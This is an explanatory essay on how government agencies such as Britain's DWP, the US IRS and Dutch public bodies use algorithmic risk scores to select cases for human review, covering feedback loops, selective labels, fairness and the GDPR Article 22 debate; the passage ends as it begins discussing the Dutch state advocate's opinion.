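# Human review of algorithmically selected cases and the feedback loops it creates

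## How a model chooses the cases that officials examine

Welfare departments, tax authorities and inspectorates have more cases than their staff can check. They commonly use algorithmic case selection, in which a computer model ranks cases by how likely each is to contain fraud, a mistake or a violation, and officials examine those at the top. The US Government Accountability Office, or GAO (2026), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used artificial intelligence for many years for tasks that include audit selection. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to screen requests for early benefit payments. Chicago has ranked restaurants for food inspection, and Rotterdam has ranked welfare recipients for investigation.

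A review is an official's examination of a case, ranging from a letter asking for documents to a full site inspection. The findings also become the agency's main evidence about the model, and often training data for its next version.

### From score to label

The cycle begins with a risk score, a number that ranks a case by how likely it is to contain fraud, error or a violation. People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of its screening tool, describes a supervised classifier, an algorithm that learns from past requests and their recorded outcomes, or labels. The algorithm estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent, and that estimate serves as the request's risk score.

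GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) describes an older system, the Dependent Database, which checks tax returns that claim refundable credits, such as the Earned Income Tax Credit for lower-paid workers. It applies fixed rules to each return, such as whether federal custody records contradict the taxpayer's claim to a child. Returns that break a rule go on to a scoring model, which until 2024 relied on patterns mined from past audits. That model combined the number of rules a return had triggered with the confidence values of those rules. GAO found that, under certain conditions, a return could trigger all the rules that another return triggered, plus others, and still get a lower score.

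Staff capacity then largely determines the cut-off. IRS staff set the month's audit workload before anyone picks a return, using a planning tool that predicts results from earlier audits and accounts for available staff hours. The system ranks the scored returns and selects from the top until it has filled the workload. A return just below the cut-off may be almost as suspect as the one just above it, and the IRS could audit a return in a well-funded year but not an identical one in a lean year. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), a study of IRS audit models, budget cuts reduced the audit rate for individual returns from 1% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2016. Cases above the cut-off are flagged, and officials normally don't look at the unflagged cases below it.

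Officials then examine the flagged cases. At DWP, an employee reads the available information on an advance request and approves or declines it. The employee sees no risk rating and isn't told that the model made the referral. The department also mixes in requests from a control group to guard against reviewer bias. Requests that neither the model nor another fraud control has stopped go through automatically. The IRS conducts its credit audits by post and, for most of them, freezes the credit portion of the refund until the audit ends.

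TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the inspector general who oversees the IRS, describes a model for mid-sized corporations. Human classifiers review its output before any return reaches an examiner. Another model, for individual returns, recommends three issues to look into, and the examiner and manager can drop any of them or add their own.

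The outcome recorded at the end of a review becomes a new label, but labels are less reliable than they look. The IRS records "change" when an audit alters the return and "no change" when it does not. However, GAO found that between 25% and 36% of the audits chosen through the Dependent Database in fiscal years 2017 to 2022 closed because the taxpayer did not respond. If the refund has not yet been sent, the IRS withholds it and counts the audit as a change. IRS officials accepted that some of the taxpayers who did not respond were probably eligible, though they cited past research suggesting that the number was not large.

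In Chicago, the label varies widely with who does the inspecting. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) compared six groups of inspectors by hit rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the official finds something wrong. The group with the highest rate cited critical violations in 40.6% of its inspections, and the group with the lowest in 2.4%. The records alone are not enough to tell whether the inspectors differ in strictness or their restaurants differ in cleanliness.

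Agencies use these outcomes for two purposes, the first of which is to report success. The IRS tracks its no-change rate, which is 100% minus the hit rate. DWP states that its advances model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. Whether a programme looks successful can depend on the measure. Under Targeted Case Review, in which DWP staff recheck Universal Credit claims already in payment, 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, which was below the department's expectation. Yet the programme's estimated savings over three years were £581 million, more than the expected £525 million. These figures come from *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Similarly, in a pilot that TIGTA reviewed, a new IRS selection model was expected to yield more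 tax per hour of examination but also more audits that found nothing.

Agencies also use the outcomes of past cases to build and retrain their models. DWP built its model on the outcomes of past advance requests and retrains it when performance drops significantly or when a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities. At the IRS, past audits shaped both the scores and the planning tool that sets how many returns of each type to audit. A feedback loop forms when a model's selections produce the data that shape its later selections.

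Agencies do not always feed examination results back into their models. Three of the IRS projects that TIGTA examined use unsupervised learning, in which the algorithm looks for unusual patterns in current returns and needs no labels. TIGTA thought this wasteful and urged the IRS to use examination results, and the IRS agreed. One obstacle is delay, because the corporate examinations that closed in fiscal year 2023 took more than a year on average. The IRS bases its main scoring formula for individual returns on audits from the National Research Program, which it conducts to get a statistically valid picture of compliance. However, in simulations in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of IRS audit selection, models that learned only from randomly chosen audits recovered between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less than models that also learned from selected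 ones. According to the same study, adding the selected audits risks making biases worse.

### What counts as a wrong claim

A hit is not proof of fraud, which usually requires intent. Gilman's article on welfare fraud algorithms, *Code and Consequences* (2026), defines fraud as an intentional misrepresentation or omission made to obtain benefits for which a person is not eligible. Official overpayment totals also include mistakes. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) divides DWP's estimated overpayments for 2025-26 into £6.8 billion of fraud, £2.0 billion of error by claimants and £1.1 billion of error by officials. About 30% of the total therefore involves no suspicion of dishonesty, and DWP's definition of fraud requires only "a suspicion of fraudulent intent", not proof.

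The line between claimant error and official error is disputed. DWP sometimes blames the claimant for misreporting income from another benefit when its own records already show that income. The head of the National Audit Office has argued since 2018-19 that these cases are official errors.

It is not always clear whether a model is meant to detect fraud or any kind of error. DWP's public record describes the output of the advances model as the probability that a request is fraudulent. But *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), a study of 51 freedom of information requests, reports a reply in which DWP said the model flags requests for a high risk of "incorrectness" and does not refer them for fraud investigation. The IRS aims its audits at noncompliance, whether deliberate or accidental.

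The distinction between fraud and error matters most when no one reviews a system's decisions. Michigan's MiDAS system accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud over two years with no human involvement, and an audit later found 93% of the accusations wrong. The system also did not separate fraud from innocent mistakes, Gilman writes. She holds that before the pandemic most American welfare "fraud" was honest error or theft by others in the system, such as caseworkers. This seems to conflict with DWP's estimate that fraud dominates, though the two describe different countries and years, and DWP defines fraud more loosely. Here, "wrong claim" means any claim that the agency has paid incorrectly, whatever the cause.

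### A worked example

Suppose an agency handles 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are wrong. The base rate, the share of all cases that are wrong, is therefore 10%. Staff can review 500 claims, and they judge each one correctly. If the agency chose those 500 at random, it would expect to find about 50 wrong ones. Suppose a model chooses them instead, and 150 of the 500 are wrong.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | All claims |
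|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 150 (seen) | 350 (seen) | 500 (seen) |
| Unflagged, never opened | 850 (hidden) | 8,650 (hidden) | 9,500 (seen) |
| All claims | 1,000 (hidden) | 9,000 (hidden) | 10,000 (seen) |

The agency can fill in the top row and the right-hand column. It knows how many claims it did not examine, but not how they divide among the other columns. Statisticians call this condition selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for the cases previously selected for examination.

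The hit rate is 150 out of 500, or 30% (machine learning researchers call it precision). Recall, the share of all wrong cases that the selection catches, is 150 out of 1,000, or 15%. The two are linked:

recall = (hit rate ÷ base rate) × (cases reviewed ÷ all cases)

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, 10% of which are wrong, and can examine 500. If 30% of the claims its model flags are wrong, the model's recall, or the share of all wrong claims that it flags, is (30% ÷ 10%) × (500 ÷ 10,000), which is 15%. The first factor is how much better the model does than chance, and the second is the share of claims the agency can examine. Even if all 500 flagged claims were wrong, recall would be only 50%. The model also barely reduces the error rate among the unexamined claims, which is 8.9% (850 of 9,500), compared with 10% if the agency had chosen claims at random.

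DWP's "three times" figure covers only the first factor. It could mean a hit rate of 30% against 10%, or 3% against 1%, and the department will not disclose how widely it uses the model. A letter to MPs from Peter Schofield, the department's top official, gives some sense of the second factor. According to the letter, reported in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, over three years the model identified around 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then rejected, and directly saved less than £5 million. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25 alone, so a model can do much better than chance and still affect a very small share of the total.

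An agency can estimate the bottom row of the table by paying for a separate check of randomly chosen cases. For its 2024-25 statistics, DWP drew about 12,900 benefit claims at random, 0.05% of all claims for the benefits it measured that year, and asked the claimants for evidence (*Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025*). Such a sample gives estimates for a whole benefit. Its headline rates are shares of money rather than of cases, so they are not base rates in the sense used here.

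### Changing the order or leaving cases out

The hidden cells exist because the agency never examines the unflagged claims. Some agencies do examine the cases their models rank low. Chicago's health department routinely inspects more than 15,000 food establishments, most of them twice a year and lower-risk ones once a year or every other year. Kannan and colleagues note that the city designed its model to change the timing of these visits without changing how often they happen. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes a schedule in which restaurants are visited in descending order of score. If the 10,000 claims were restaurants on such a list, inspectors would find the 850 missed cases later in the round and could fill in every hidden cell.

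Chicago's model for ordering food inspections can delay the discovery of critical violations in some parts of the city. The city tested the model by rearranging two months of past inspections. Its *Food Inspection Forecasting* reports that inspectors would have found 69% of the establishments with critical violations in the first half of the work, against 55% in the usual order, and would have reached them about seven and a half days sooner on average. But the gain was uneven. In a wider simulation, Singh and colleagues found that two of the city's nine regions waited at least ten days longer than the average for inspectors to detect a critical violation, largely because the model favoured restaurants whose inspectors cite many violations.

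Chicago inspects all the places it regulates, so it can count violations across all of them, which most benefit agencies cannot do. In the model's training data, 14.1% of inspections found at least one critical violation. The count depends partly on when inspectors visit, because a kitchen's condition changes. Violations involving food temperature are more common in summer, so moving a visit from July to March may change a restaurant's label.

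Tax and welfare agencies mostly use models to exclude cases from review. An unflagged tax return usually stays as the taxpayer filed it, and an unflagged advance goes to the claimant, so any error goes unnoticed unless another control catches it. A tool that only reorders inspections can also end up excluding cases if staff cuts stop a round before inspectors reach the bottom of the list.

People who accept every number in the table can still disagree about the practice. DWP says its model decides nothing because an employee rules on each request it refers. Critics answer that choosing whom to examine is already a decision, with consequences for the people chosen and for the money paid out unchecked. It is also unclear how much can be concluded from a 30% hit rate when 9,500 claims were not examined. If the model is retrained on the results of flagged cases, a group that officials once over-examined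 may continue to be selected for review, and researchers disagree about how entrenched this bias becomes in practice. The usual proposal is to review some unflagged cases chosen at random. Each of these reviews takes the place of one for a case more likely to have a problem, and people also disagree about whether an agency can do enough of them to correct the bias.

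## The view that the official decides and the model only sorts

Agencies that use algorithms to pick cases usually defend the practice by saying that the model only ranks the cases and an official decides each one. If so, a risk score affects who gets a letter and when, but a wrong refusal or bill is the official's mistake and can be appealed like any other.

### Why agencies say they must select

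The argument starts with a staff shortage, because supervisory bodies never have enough inspectors for the people and businesses they oversee. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) studied the selection tools that Dutch public bodies use, and report in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* that most of these tools exist to make the best use of limited staff.

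Britain has the same problem on a larger scale. The Department for Work and Pensions' *DWP blocks 1 billion in incorrect payments* reports that staff have looked at more than one million Universal Credit cases under Targeted Case Review. Yet the department's October 2026 press release, *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, estimates that undeclared savings and time spent abroad cost £1.5 billion in 2025-26 in Universal Credit and Pension Credit alone. An agency in that position can't examine everyone, so it has to choose whom to review.

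Without the model, staff would still select cases, using tip-offs, hunches and rules of thumb. A tip-off depends on whether a claimant has a hostile neighbour, and a hunch usually leaves no record that anyone could check for bias. An agency can at least write down a model's criteria, test them and change them. The two methods also overlap. Drouen and colleagues found that some Dutch tools were based on what staff had learned from choosing cases themselves, and that most were simple decision trees. Such a tool may reproduce their hunches, so it is hard to call it neutral or to blame it for selection that was already happening.

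Agencies point out that a flag doesn't change anyone's entitlement. In October 2026 DWP issued its first notice requiring banks to check accounts that receive certain benefits and report those that may break the eligibility rules, for instance because the holder has undeclared savings. DWP said in its press release that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing" and that nobody can decide a person's entitlement on the bank's information alone. The banks apply eligibility rules and don't predict anyone's behaviour, but DWP defends its predictive models in much the same way. The press release also opens by putting "benefits cheats" on notice, so a claimant who gets a letter after a bank flag may not find the flag as neutral as the department describes it.

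Lastly, defenders say that an official checks the facts before anything happens. This requirement rules out systems like Michigan's MiDAS, which had no such official. DWP says reviews can also help claimants, because an unnoticed overpayment grows into a debt they later have to repay.

### What DWP told Parliament and the press

DWP has made this defence in similar words for several years. In May 2023 an MP asked whether it would publish details of the machine learning it was trialling on advance requests. The minister replied that the department uses data and analytics "to identify claims that may warrant closer inspection" (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2023).

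In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion DWP had upheld, and how both rates differed by protected characteristic (traits such as age, disability and race that equality law covers). UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records DWP's reply of 22 October that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply also lists other measures against fraud, including Targeted Case Review and up to 3,000 extra counter-fraud staff, but gives no referral or outcome figures.

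The answer depends heavily on the words "directly" and "fraud investigation". It excludes the requests that the advances model sends to staff, because DWP does not count those referrals as fraud investigations. It would also exclude a claim that a model picks for review and an official later passes to investigators. The answer can therefore be accurate without giving the number of people a model has brought to an official's attention, which seems to be what the MP wanted to know.

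The following month DWP confirmed a trial of a machine learning model that helps staff pick Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that Dame Sarah Healey, the department's permanent secretary, described it as a way to help officials prioritise, with human judgement at the centre. A spokesperson said a member of staff would always decide each selected case. The department will keep some of the model's criteria secret to protect the benefit system, and Healey said it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

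The October answer and the November confirmation don't contradict each other as long as a review doesn't count as a fraud investigation. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that has criticised DWP's earlier tools for disproportionately flagging older, disabled and non-UK claimants, is less concerned with the label than with the fact that only 21% of the reviews find a payment error, so most people reviewed had a correct claim. DWP's promise about who takes the final decision doesn't answer that objection, because these claimants would mostly get the right decision anyway.

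### The Dutch regulator's advice

Unlike these statements, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) tries to explain why a flag should count for so little in law. It is a letter of 10 October 2024 from the Dutch data protection authority to the state secretary for taxation, who had asked whether the tax service needed a new law to go on sorting tax returns automatically. The government's lawyer had thought it probable that such sorting could fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 protects people from decisions made by a computer alone that have legal effects for them or affect them to a similarly significant degree. Dutch law lifts this ban for public bodies, except for decisions based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person.

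The authority rejected the view that the model only sorts. It defined profiling broadly and gave the example of a rule that selects everyone who reports a certain amount of money. The tax service is profiling if it applies the rule because people with that amount tend to make mistakes in their returns, but not if it does so because a statutory rate starts at that amount. The authority also wrote that if a system marks 1% of applications as risky, the other 99% have been profiled too, and have received a low-risk profile.

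It also read the word "decision" to cover any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. Sending a return to an official, or not sending it, is therefore a decision based on profiling, which is much more than most agencies concede.

Their defence survives because the rule covers only decisions with legal or significant effects. A flag does not change anyone's legal position. In the authority's view, having to supply more information, wait longer for an assessment or go through a foreseeable, routine check does not normally affect a person significantly, and neither does a higher chance that someone will discover an error. Anyone who applies for money or files a return can expect that. An unannounced home visit made only because a computer picked the address is different. The test is whether this kind of decision could seriously affect people, so an agency can't defend itself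 by showing that a particular person was barely affected.

The authority then applied this to tax returns. The tax service assesses an unflagged return automatically, using the taxpayer's own figures and data it already holds, such as data from banks and employers. This assessment has legal effect, but the profiling has not changed its content, so the authority treated it as a separate decision that ordinary Dutch administrative law covers adequately. When the system flags a return, an official checks whether the assumption behind the flag holds in that case, so any correction is based on the facts and not on the profile. For example, if a rule flags first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes, the official finds out whether this homeowner made one.

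An agency may select cases in this way without a special law only if it meets five conditions:

1. It has investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it, which includes basing its selection rules on relevant statistical and validated research.
2. It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs all the same, since harmless-looking criteria can still pick out too many people from one group. It may not use a rule whose criteria nobody can properly test, and the authority gives the weights of a neural network as an example of such criteria.
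3. The flag has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention, which requires an official who knows how the selection works and can prevent or change what follows.
4. The flag does not automatically have other significant effects, as it might if the agency stored the result or shared it for other uses.
5. The person can learn of the selection and the reason for it, at the latest when the agency announces its final decision. Before then the agency may hold back details that would defeat the purpose of the check.

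Under the third condition, the authority regards a home visit as a fully automated decision based on profiling if the computer in practice determines whether the visit takes place and the official who goes doesn't know how the selection rule works. That decision is unlawful unless a specific law authorizes it, even though an official carries out the visit.

A full check of a tax return does not normally have a significant effect on the taxpayer, but it can if the same person is checked year after year. The authority gives the example of a system in which a flag in one year is a reason for a flag in later years, with a full check each time. It has the same concern about selection rules that give certain groups or individuals a structurally and substantially higher chance of corrections and investigations. In these cases it wants the agency to change or drop the rule, and to seek a specific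 law only if the effect is really necessary. An agency that argues that its checks have no significant effect therefore has to know how often it selects the same people, which it can't learn by looking at one case at a time.

The letter is a legal opinion, and the authority says it did no investigation of its own. It did not establish whether the tax service or any other body was breaking the rules, and nobody had claimed that the tax service's flags repeated themselves in the way the authority warned about. Dutch legal scholars have also disputed its reading of Article 22, arguing in part that the EU's highest court pays more attention to how strongly a score influences the official than to how well the official understands it.

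### How far Dutch agencies met the conditions

The Dutch cabinet accepted the advice and told public bodies to put the conditions into practice. The study by Drouen and colleagues, which the research firm Pro Facto published in December 2025, aimed to find out how far they had done so. A network of public service bodies commissioned it and the interior ministry paid. The researchers approached 86 members of the network and received 36 complete responses. A single-question follow-up raised the number of respondents to 50. Of these, 22% used automated selection tools, 68% did not and 10% did not know. The researchers also held group interviews with 11 bodies.

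This is thin evidence about practice. The researchers call the survey results indicative because so few bodies responded, and they did not examine any tool in use. The study leaves out municipalities, which run social assistance in the Netherlands, because a call through their association produced one reply. The interviews are informative about how agencies reason about their own tools, because the interviewees build and use them.

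Many of the bodies saw no connection between the selection and the judgement that followed. They said the tool sets priorities for staff, and the official then treats the file like any other. They also pointed to the many steps in between. In one typical sequence, an inspector receives a case from the system, reads the file and the person's enforcement history, visits the home, establishes a violation and only then imposes a fine. One body acknowledged that its system might lead to more visits but stressed that nobody receives a decision from it, though the Dutch authority would want to know who decided on the visit.

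The researchers noticed that the bodies made this claim firmly but offered nothing to support it. An official who knows that a risk tool has picked a file may read it more strictly, and nobody had checked whether this happens. If it does, it would affect fairness and also inflate the model's hit rate, because officials who look harder at flagged files will find more wrong with them.

A few bodies try to prevent this by adding randomly chosen people to the list of flagged ones. One explained that it does random checks despite the cost because staff who see only offenders begin to think that people in general are inclined to offend. Another, whose tool selects clients for extra help, hides the score from its advisers and doesn't tell them which clients were chosen at random. DWP handles advance requests in a similar way.

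Hiding the score makes it harder to meet the Dutch authority's third condition, because an official can't test the assumption behind a flag without knowing what it was. Some Dutch bodies deliberately keep the decision tree from staff so that they approach the file without prejudice. One admitted that its employees get no explanation of what the system has done, and that this falls just short of what the authority asks. An agency could teach staff how the tool works in general and still hide the individual score, but the reviewer would then know only several possible reasons for the flag. The study doesn't settle whether hiding the score or explaining the flag protects claimants better, and the answer quite possibly differs between a quick look at a form and an inspection at someone's home.

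The results on the other conditions were weaker. The researchers could not establish whether, or to what extent, the tools were based on relevant statistical and validated research, partly because many bodies were still working out which tools they had and why earlier colleagues had introduced them. All 11 bodies reviewed their tools periodically in some form, but most did not include a set check for discriminatory results in the review. One body told the researchers that it aims for no more than 50% effectiveness because it thinks a more accurate tool would probably focus too narrowly on certain groups. Directly comparing who gets flagged would be a better check for discrimination than this guess.

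The bodies also did not mention in their decisions that they had used automated selection, although the authority requires them to disclose this. Some may have left it out because they believed that selection did not influence the outcome. The researchers found no sign in the interviews that results were being stored or shared automatically for other purposes. However, with the older tools in particular, they could not rule out that some people came up for checks more often than others, which could turn an ordinary check into a significant one.

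### Where the argument applies

Officials decide only the cases they open, which in the earlier example are 500 of 10,000 claims. For the rest, the last relevant step is the model not flagging them. The Dutch authority openly describes the assessment of an unflagged tax return as fully automated.

The defence is good for the 500 people flagged. The model is wrong about 350 of them, and a competent official who checks the facts will clear all 350. They may lose time and sleep, but they keep their money. Human review protects flagged people from wrong decisions when officials have the time, knowledge and authority to disagree with a flag, and systems without it have done far more damage.

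The official's review offers no protection against missed cases, so the 850 wrong claims that the model passes over stay wrong however careful the official is. The authority's reasoning does not cover these cases either, because data protection law is concerned with harm to the individual, and a person whose overpayment goes unnoticed has not been harmed, at least until the debt comes to light. The loss to public funds is a separate question. Unflagged people who made a mistake at their own expense do lose out, and a model trained to find overpayments is not designed to detect such mistakes. The authority thinks that a government may not use automation only to protect itself, and that signs of a mistake at the citizen's expense should also prompt a correction or a question to the citizen.

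The agencies' defence also doesn't cover who is flagged. If 300 of the 350 correct claims came from a single district, the official would still clear them all and no entitlement would change, so the agencies' argument would be just as true as if the claims were spread evenly across the country. An agency that wants to show that its selection is fair needs figures on whom the model picks and what officials find, broken down by group. The MP asked DWP for these figures in October 2026 and did not get them.

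Agencies are right that critics sometimes write as if nobody had to be selected. Limited capacity to review cases justifies having some method of selection, but it doesn't justify a particular one. An agency has to measure whether its model finds more wrong claims than a random draw or an experienced caseworker would, and it has to include cases that its staff never opened as well as those they did.

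## The view that choosing whom to examine is itself a decision

Critics of algorithmic selection accept that an official rules on each flagged claim, but object that the selection has consequences before then. People whose correct claims are flagged have to prove that they are correct, sometimes more than once, and no official examines the claims that the model leaves out. On this view, an agency that picks 500 claims out of 10,000 has made a decision about all 10,000, and even a careful official can correct only part of it.

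### What a review costs the person picked

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) puts many people whose claims are correct through its Targeted Case Review. According to its *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), staff completed 1,149,940 reviews between the programme's start in 2022 and March 2025 and found 243,600 incorrect claims, or 21%. They found nothing wrong in the other 906,000 or so. DWP was underpaying some of the incorrect claims, so a review can leave a claimant better off.

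The Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School and an advice charity studied the claimants' side of the programme. Their report, *Millions Reviewed*, came out in September 2026 on the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* page. According to a Polish Express news article on the findings, *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, DWP now rechecks more than a million awards a year. Claimants have 14 days to send evidence, which can include documents from years earlier, and risk losing the benefit if they fail. They often don't understand why DWP is checking them.

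The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) says that these reviews are not fraud investigations, but a review can lead to one before anybody has found an error. Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues point out in *Targeted Case Reviews* (2023) that a claimant's failure to respond is enough for a referral on suspicion of fraud. DWP can also suspend payments during a review. Stevens explains in *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, an article for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, that claimants cannot appeal against a suspension and would have to ask a court for judicial review. They can appeal only after DWP has made a decision on their entitlement and reconsidered it. The assurance that claimants can appeal a wrong decision therefore doesn't help them in the weeks before DWP makes a decision.

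Some checks suspend payments before establishing whether the claimant is still entitled to them. In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended child benefit for families whose travel records suggested that they had left the country. It had dropped an upfront check against payroll data, which could have shown that a parent still worked in Britain. The families went without payments even though their entitlement had not changed. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* reports that HMRC has since restored the check and lets claimants send evidence online. The National Audit Office told HMRC to reconsider such an exercise if it lacks the staff to run it as planned.

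Reviews can also recur. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose review ran from August 2024 to July 2025 and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. The Independent Case Examiner, who handles unresolved complaints about DWP, found that DWP had given her wrong advice about service charges. DWP began a new review less than three months later, although it is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. It apologised, restarted the review in March 2026 and opened another in November, again too early. Her doctor had told DWP she was a suicide risk. DWP has now apologised for her distress and told her it will not review her again.

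One case can't establish how often this happens. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the programme, draws on 22 interviews with claimants. The interviews can't establish that either, but they gave the researchers reason to question whether the process is fair. The Lab wants DWP to review each person no more than once a year.

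Çapkurt (2025) recounts in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* that the Dutch tax administration kept a register of fraud signals, and that half of the people on it were also on a watch list. For a long time, an official had to manually check every benefit application they made and every change to one.

DWP responds that the reviews save more than they cost. It estimates that the 2024-25 reviews will save £901 million, or about £975 each, including the future overpayments they prevented. Stevens puts the programme's budget for that year at £286 million, or roughly £310 a review. Neither figure includes the time claimants spent on the reviews or the effects of late payments on them. The programme might still be worthwhile even with a generous allowance for both. But most of the people who bear these burdens did not make the errors, and DWP's selection determines who they are.

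None of this is evidence against machine learning in particular. In the programme's early years, a DWP risk unit chose the cases through automation and data matching, and Stevens found that machine learning was apparently still at the pilot stage. DWP also started with lower-risk claims from the pandemic. In the first year, staff found 32% of the reviewed claims incorrect, which according to Stevens was about the level in DWP's random samples. By 2024-25 the share had fallen to 20%. The trial that DWP confirmed in November 2026 might improve on this, so that fewer people with correct claims would go through a review for each error found.

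### What the official never sees

In the running example, officials never review the 850 wrong claims the model misses, or the cases of most claimants who are getting too little.

Wired-Gov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* summarises a report by the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise government spending. In 2024-25 people missed out on about £3.7 billion because they had not told DWP of a change in their circumstances, up from £3.1 billion the year before. Many were disabled people whose condition had worsened. Officials' errors caused another £1.2 billion of underpayments. Overpayments were larger, at £9.5 billion, but the underpayments were still substantial. An agency could train a model to look for underpaid claimants. Whether to do so is a decision about whose cases officials examine, and the agency makes it long before a caseworker opens a file.

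Officials also can't tell whether the model flags one group more often than another that makes mistakes equally often. Suppose the 10,000 claims come from two groups of equal size with the same number of wrong claims, and the model flags four times as many people from Group A as from Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong claims | 500 | 500 |
| Flagged claims | 400 | 100 |
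| Flagged and wrong | 120 | 30 |
| Flagged and correct | 280 | 70 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 30% |
| Share of correct claims reviewed | 6.2% | 1.6% |

An official who reviews these claims finds errors in 30% of the files from each group and has no reason to suspect anything. Yet a correct claim from Group A is four times as likely to be reviewed as one from Group B. To notice this, someone has to count the flags for each group and know how many errors are in the claims that nobody opened. A difference in flags alone wouldn't prove unfairness, because one group may make more mistakes.

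DWP's analysts did look for differences in how the model that screens advance payments treats groups of claimants. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the department published its fairness analysis in detail for the first time in July 2025. The model was referring too many claimants aged 45 and over and too many non-UK nationals, so these groups were more likely to have to find and send extra evidence. DWP concluded that keeping the model was still reasonable and proportionate, given its results against the random control group. That may be the right balance, but it was a judgement about who should carry the burden of checks, and the caseworkers who approve or decline requests have no part in it.

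### How Article 22 defines a decision

In the EU, the legal dispute is about Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits solely automated decisions. The article is worded as a right, but the European Data Protection Board, which advises on the GDPR, reads it as a ban that applies even if no one invokes it, as Mireille Hildebrandt explains in a 2022 review for the online legal journal Jotwell. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract or that have the person's explicit consent, but neither is of much use to a tax office. The exception that matters to public agencies is for decisions that EU or national law authorises, provided the law also contains safeguards.

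If picking a tax return for a check falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, parliament has to pass a specific law that allows it. Otherwise, the tax agency can rely on its general powers, although the rest of the GDPR still applies.

Article 22 seems to be written for a single decision made at one moment. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) described five complications that arise when a process has several stages, some automated and some not, and all five occur in case selection.

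An agency may involve people adequately in general and still leave some individuals' cases without human input, as with the 9,500 claims that no official opens. It is also unclear whether the decision is the score, the cut-off, the official's opening of the file or the ruling at the end.

The law doesn't specify whether an effect must actually occur or only be possible. One flagged claimant may send in a bank statement and hear no more, while another loses a month's payments. If only actual effects count, the same selection could be lawful for the first claimant and unlawful for the second.

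An early automated step can also rule out later outcomes no matter how much human input follows, because an official can't correct a claim that never arrives. Lastly, focusing on the final step draws attention away from the earlier ones. Hildebrandt thinks this is perhaps the most significant of the five, since the earlier steps shape the options of the person who takes the last one. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find an interpretation that was clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases.

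### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the EU first ruled on the scope of Article 22 on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the result to banks, where an employee decides on the application. The Court had to say whether SCHUFA had made an automated decision even though it only supplied a number.

The Court held that SCHUFA had made an automated decision. Çapkurt sets out the three conditions that the Court applied, all of which must hold. First, there has to be a decision, and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Second, the decision has to rest solely on automated processing, which this calculation did even though a bank employee dealt with the application afterwards. Third, the decision has to have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court found that it did because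 an inadequate score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so the score mainly determined what the bank did.

The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in people's rights. The GDPR entitles them to useful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants couldn't get that information from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, or from the bank, which doesn't have it. The judgment does not bind British courts, because the UK had left the EU by then.

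How far the judgment applies to inspections depends on which outcome one compares with the bank's refusal. If it is the final ruling on a claim, the agencies have the better argument, because the score doesn't determine the ruling. In the running example, 350 of the 500 flagged claimants keep everything they were getting. The critics have the better argument if the outcome is whether someone is reviewed, since the score almost always determines that.

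### The state advocate's opinion

The Dutch government's own lawyers treated the review itself as the outcome that matters. The finance ministry had asked Pels Rijcken, the law firm that acts as state advocate, whether Article 22 covered the automatic sorting of tax returns and benefit applications. The firm answered in March 2024 in *Advies over geautomatiseerde selectietechniek*.

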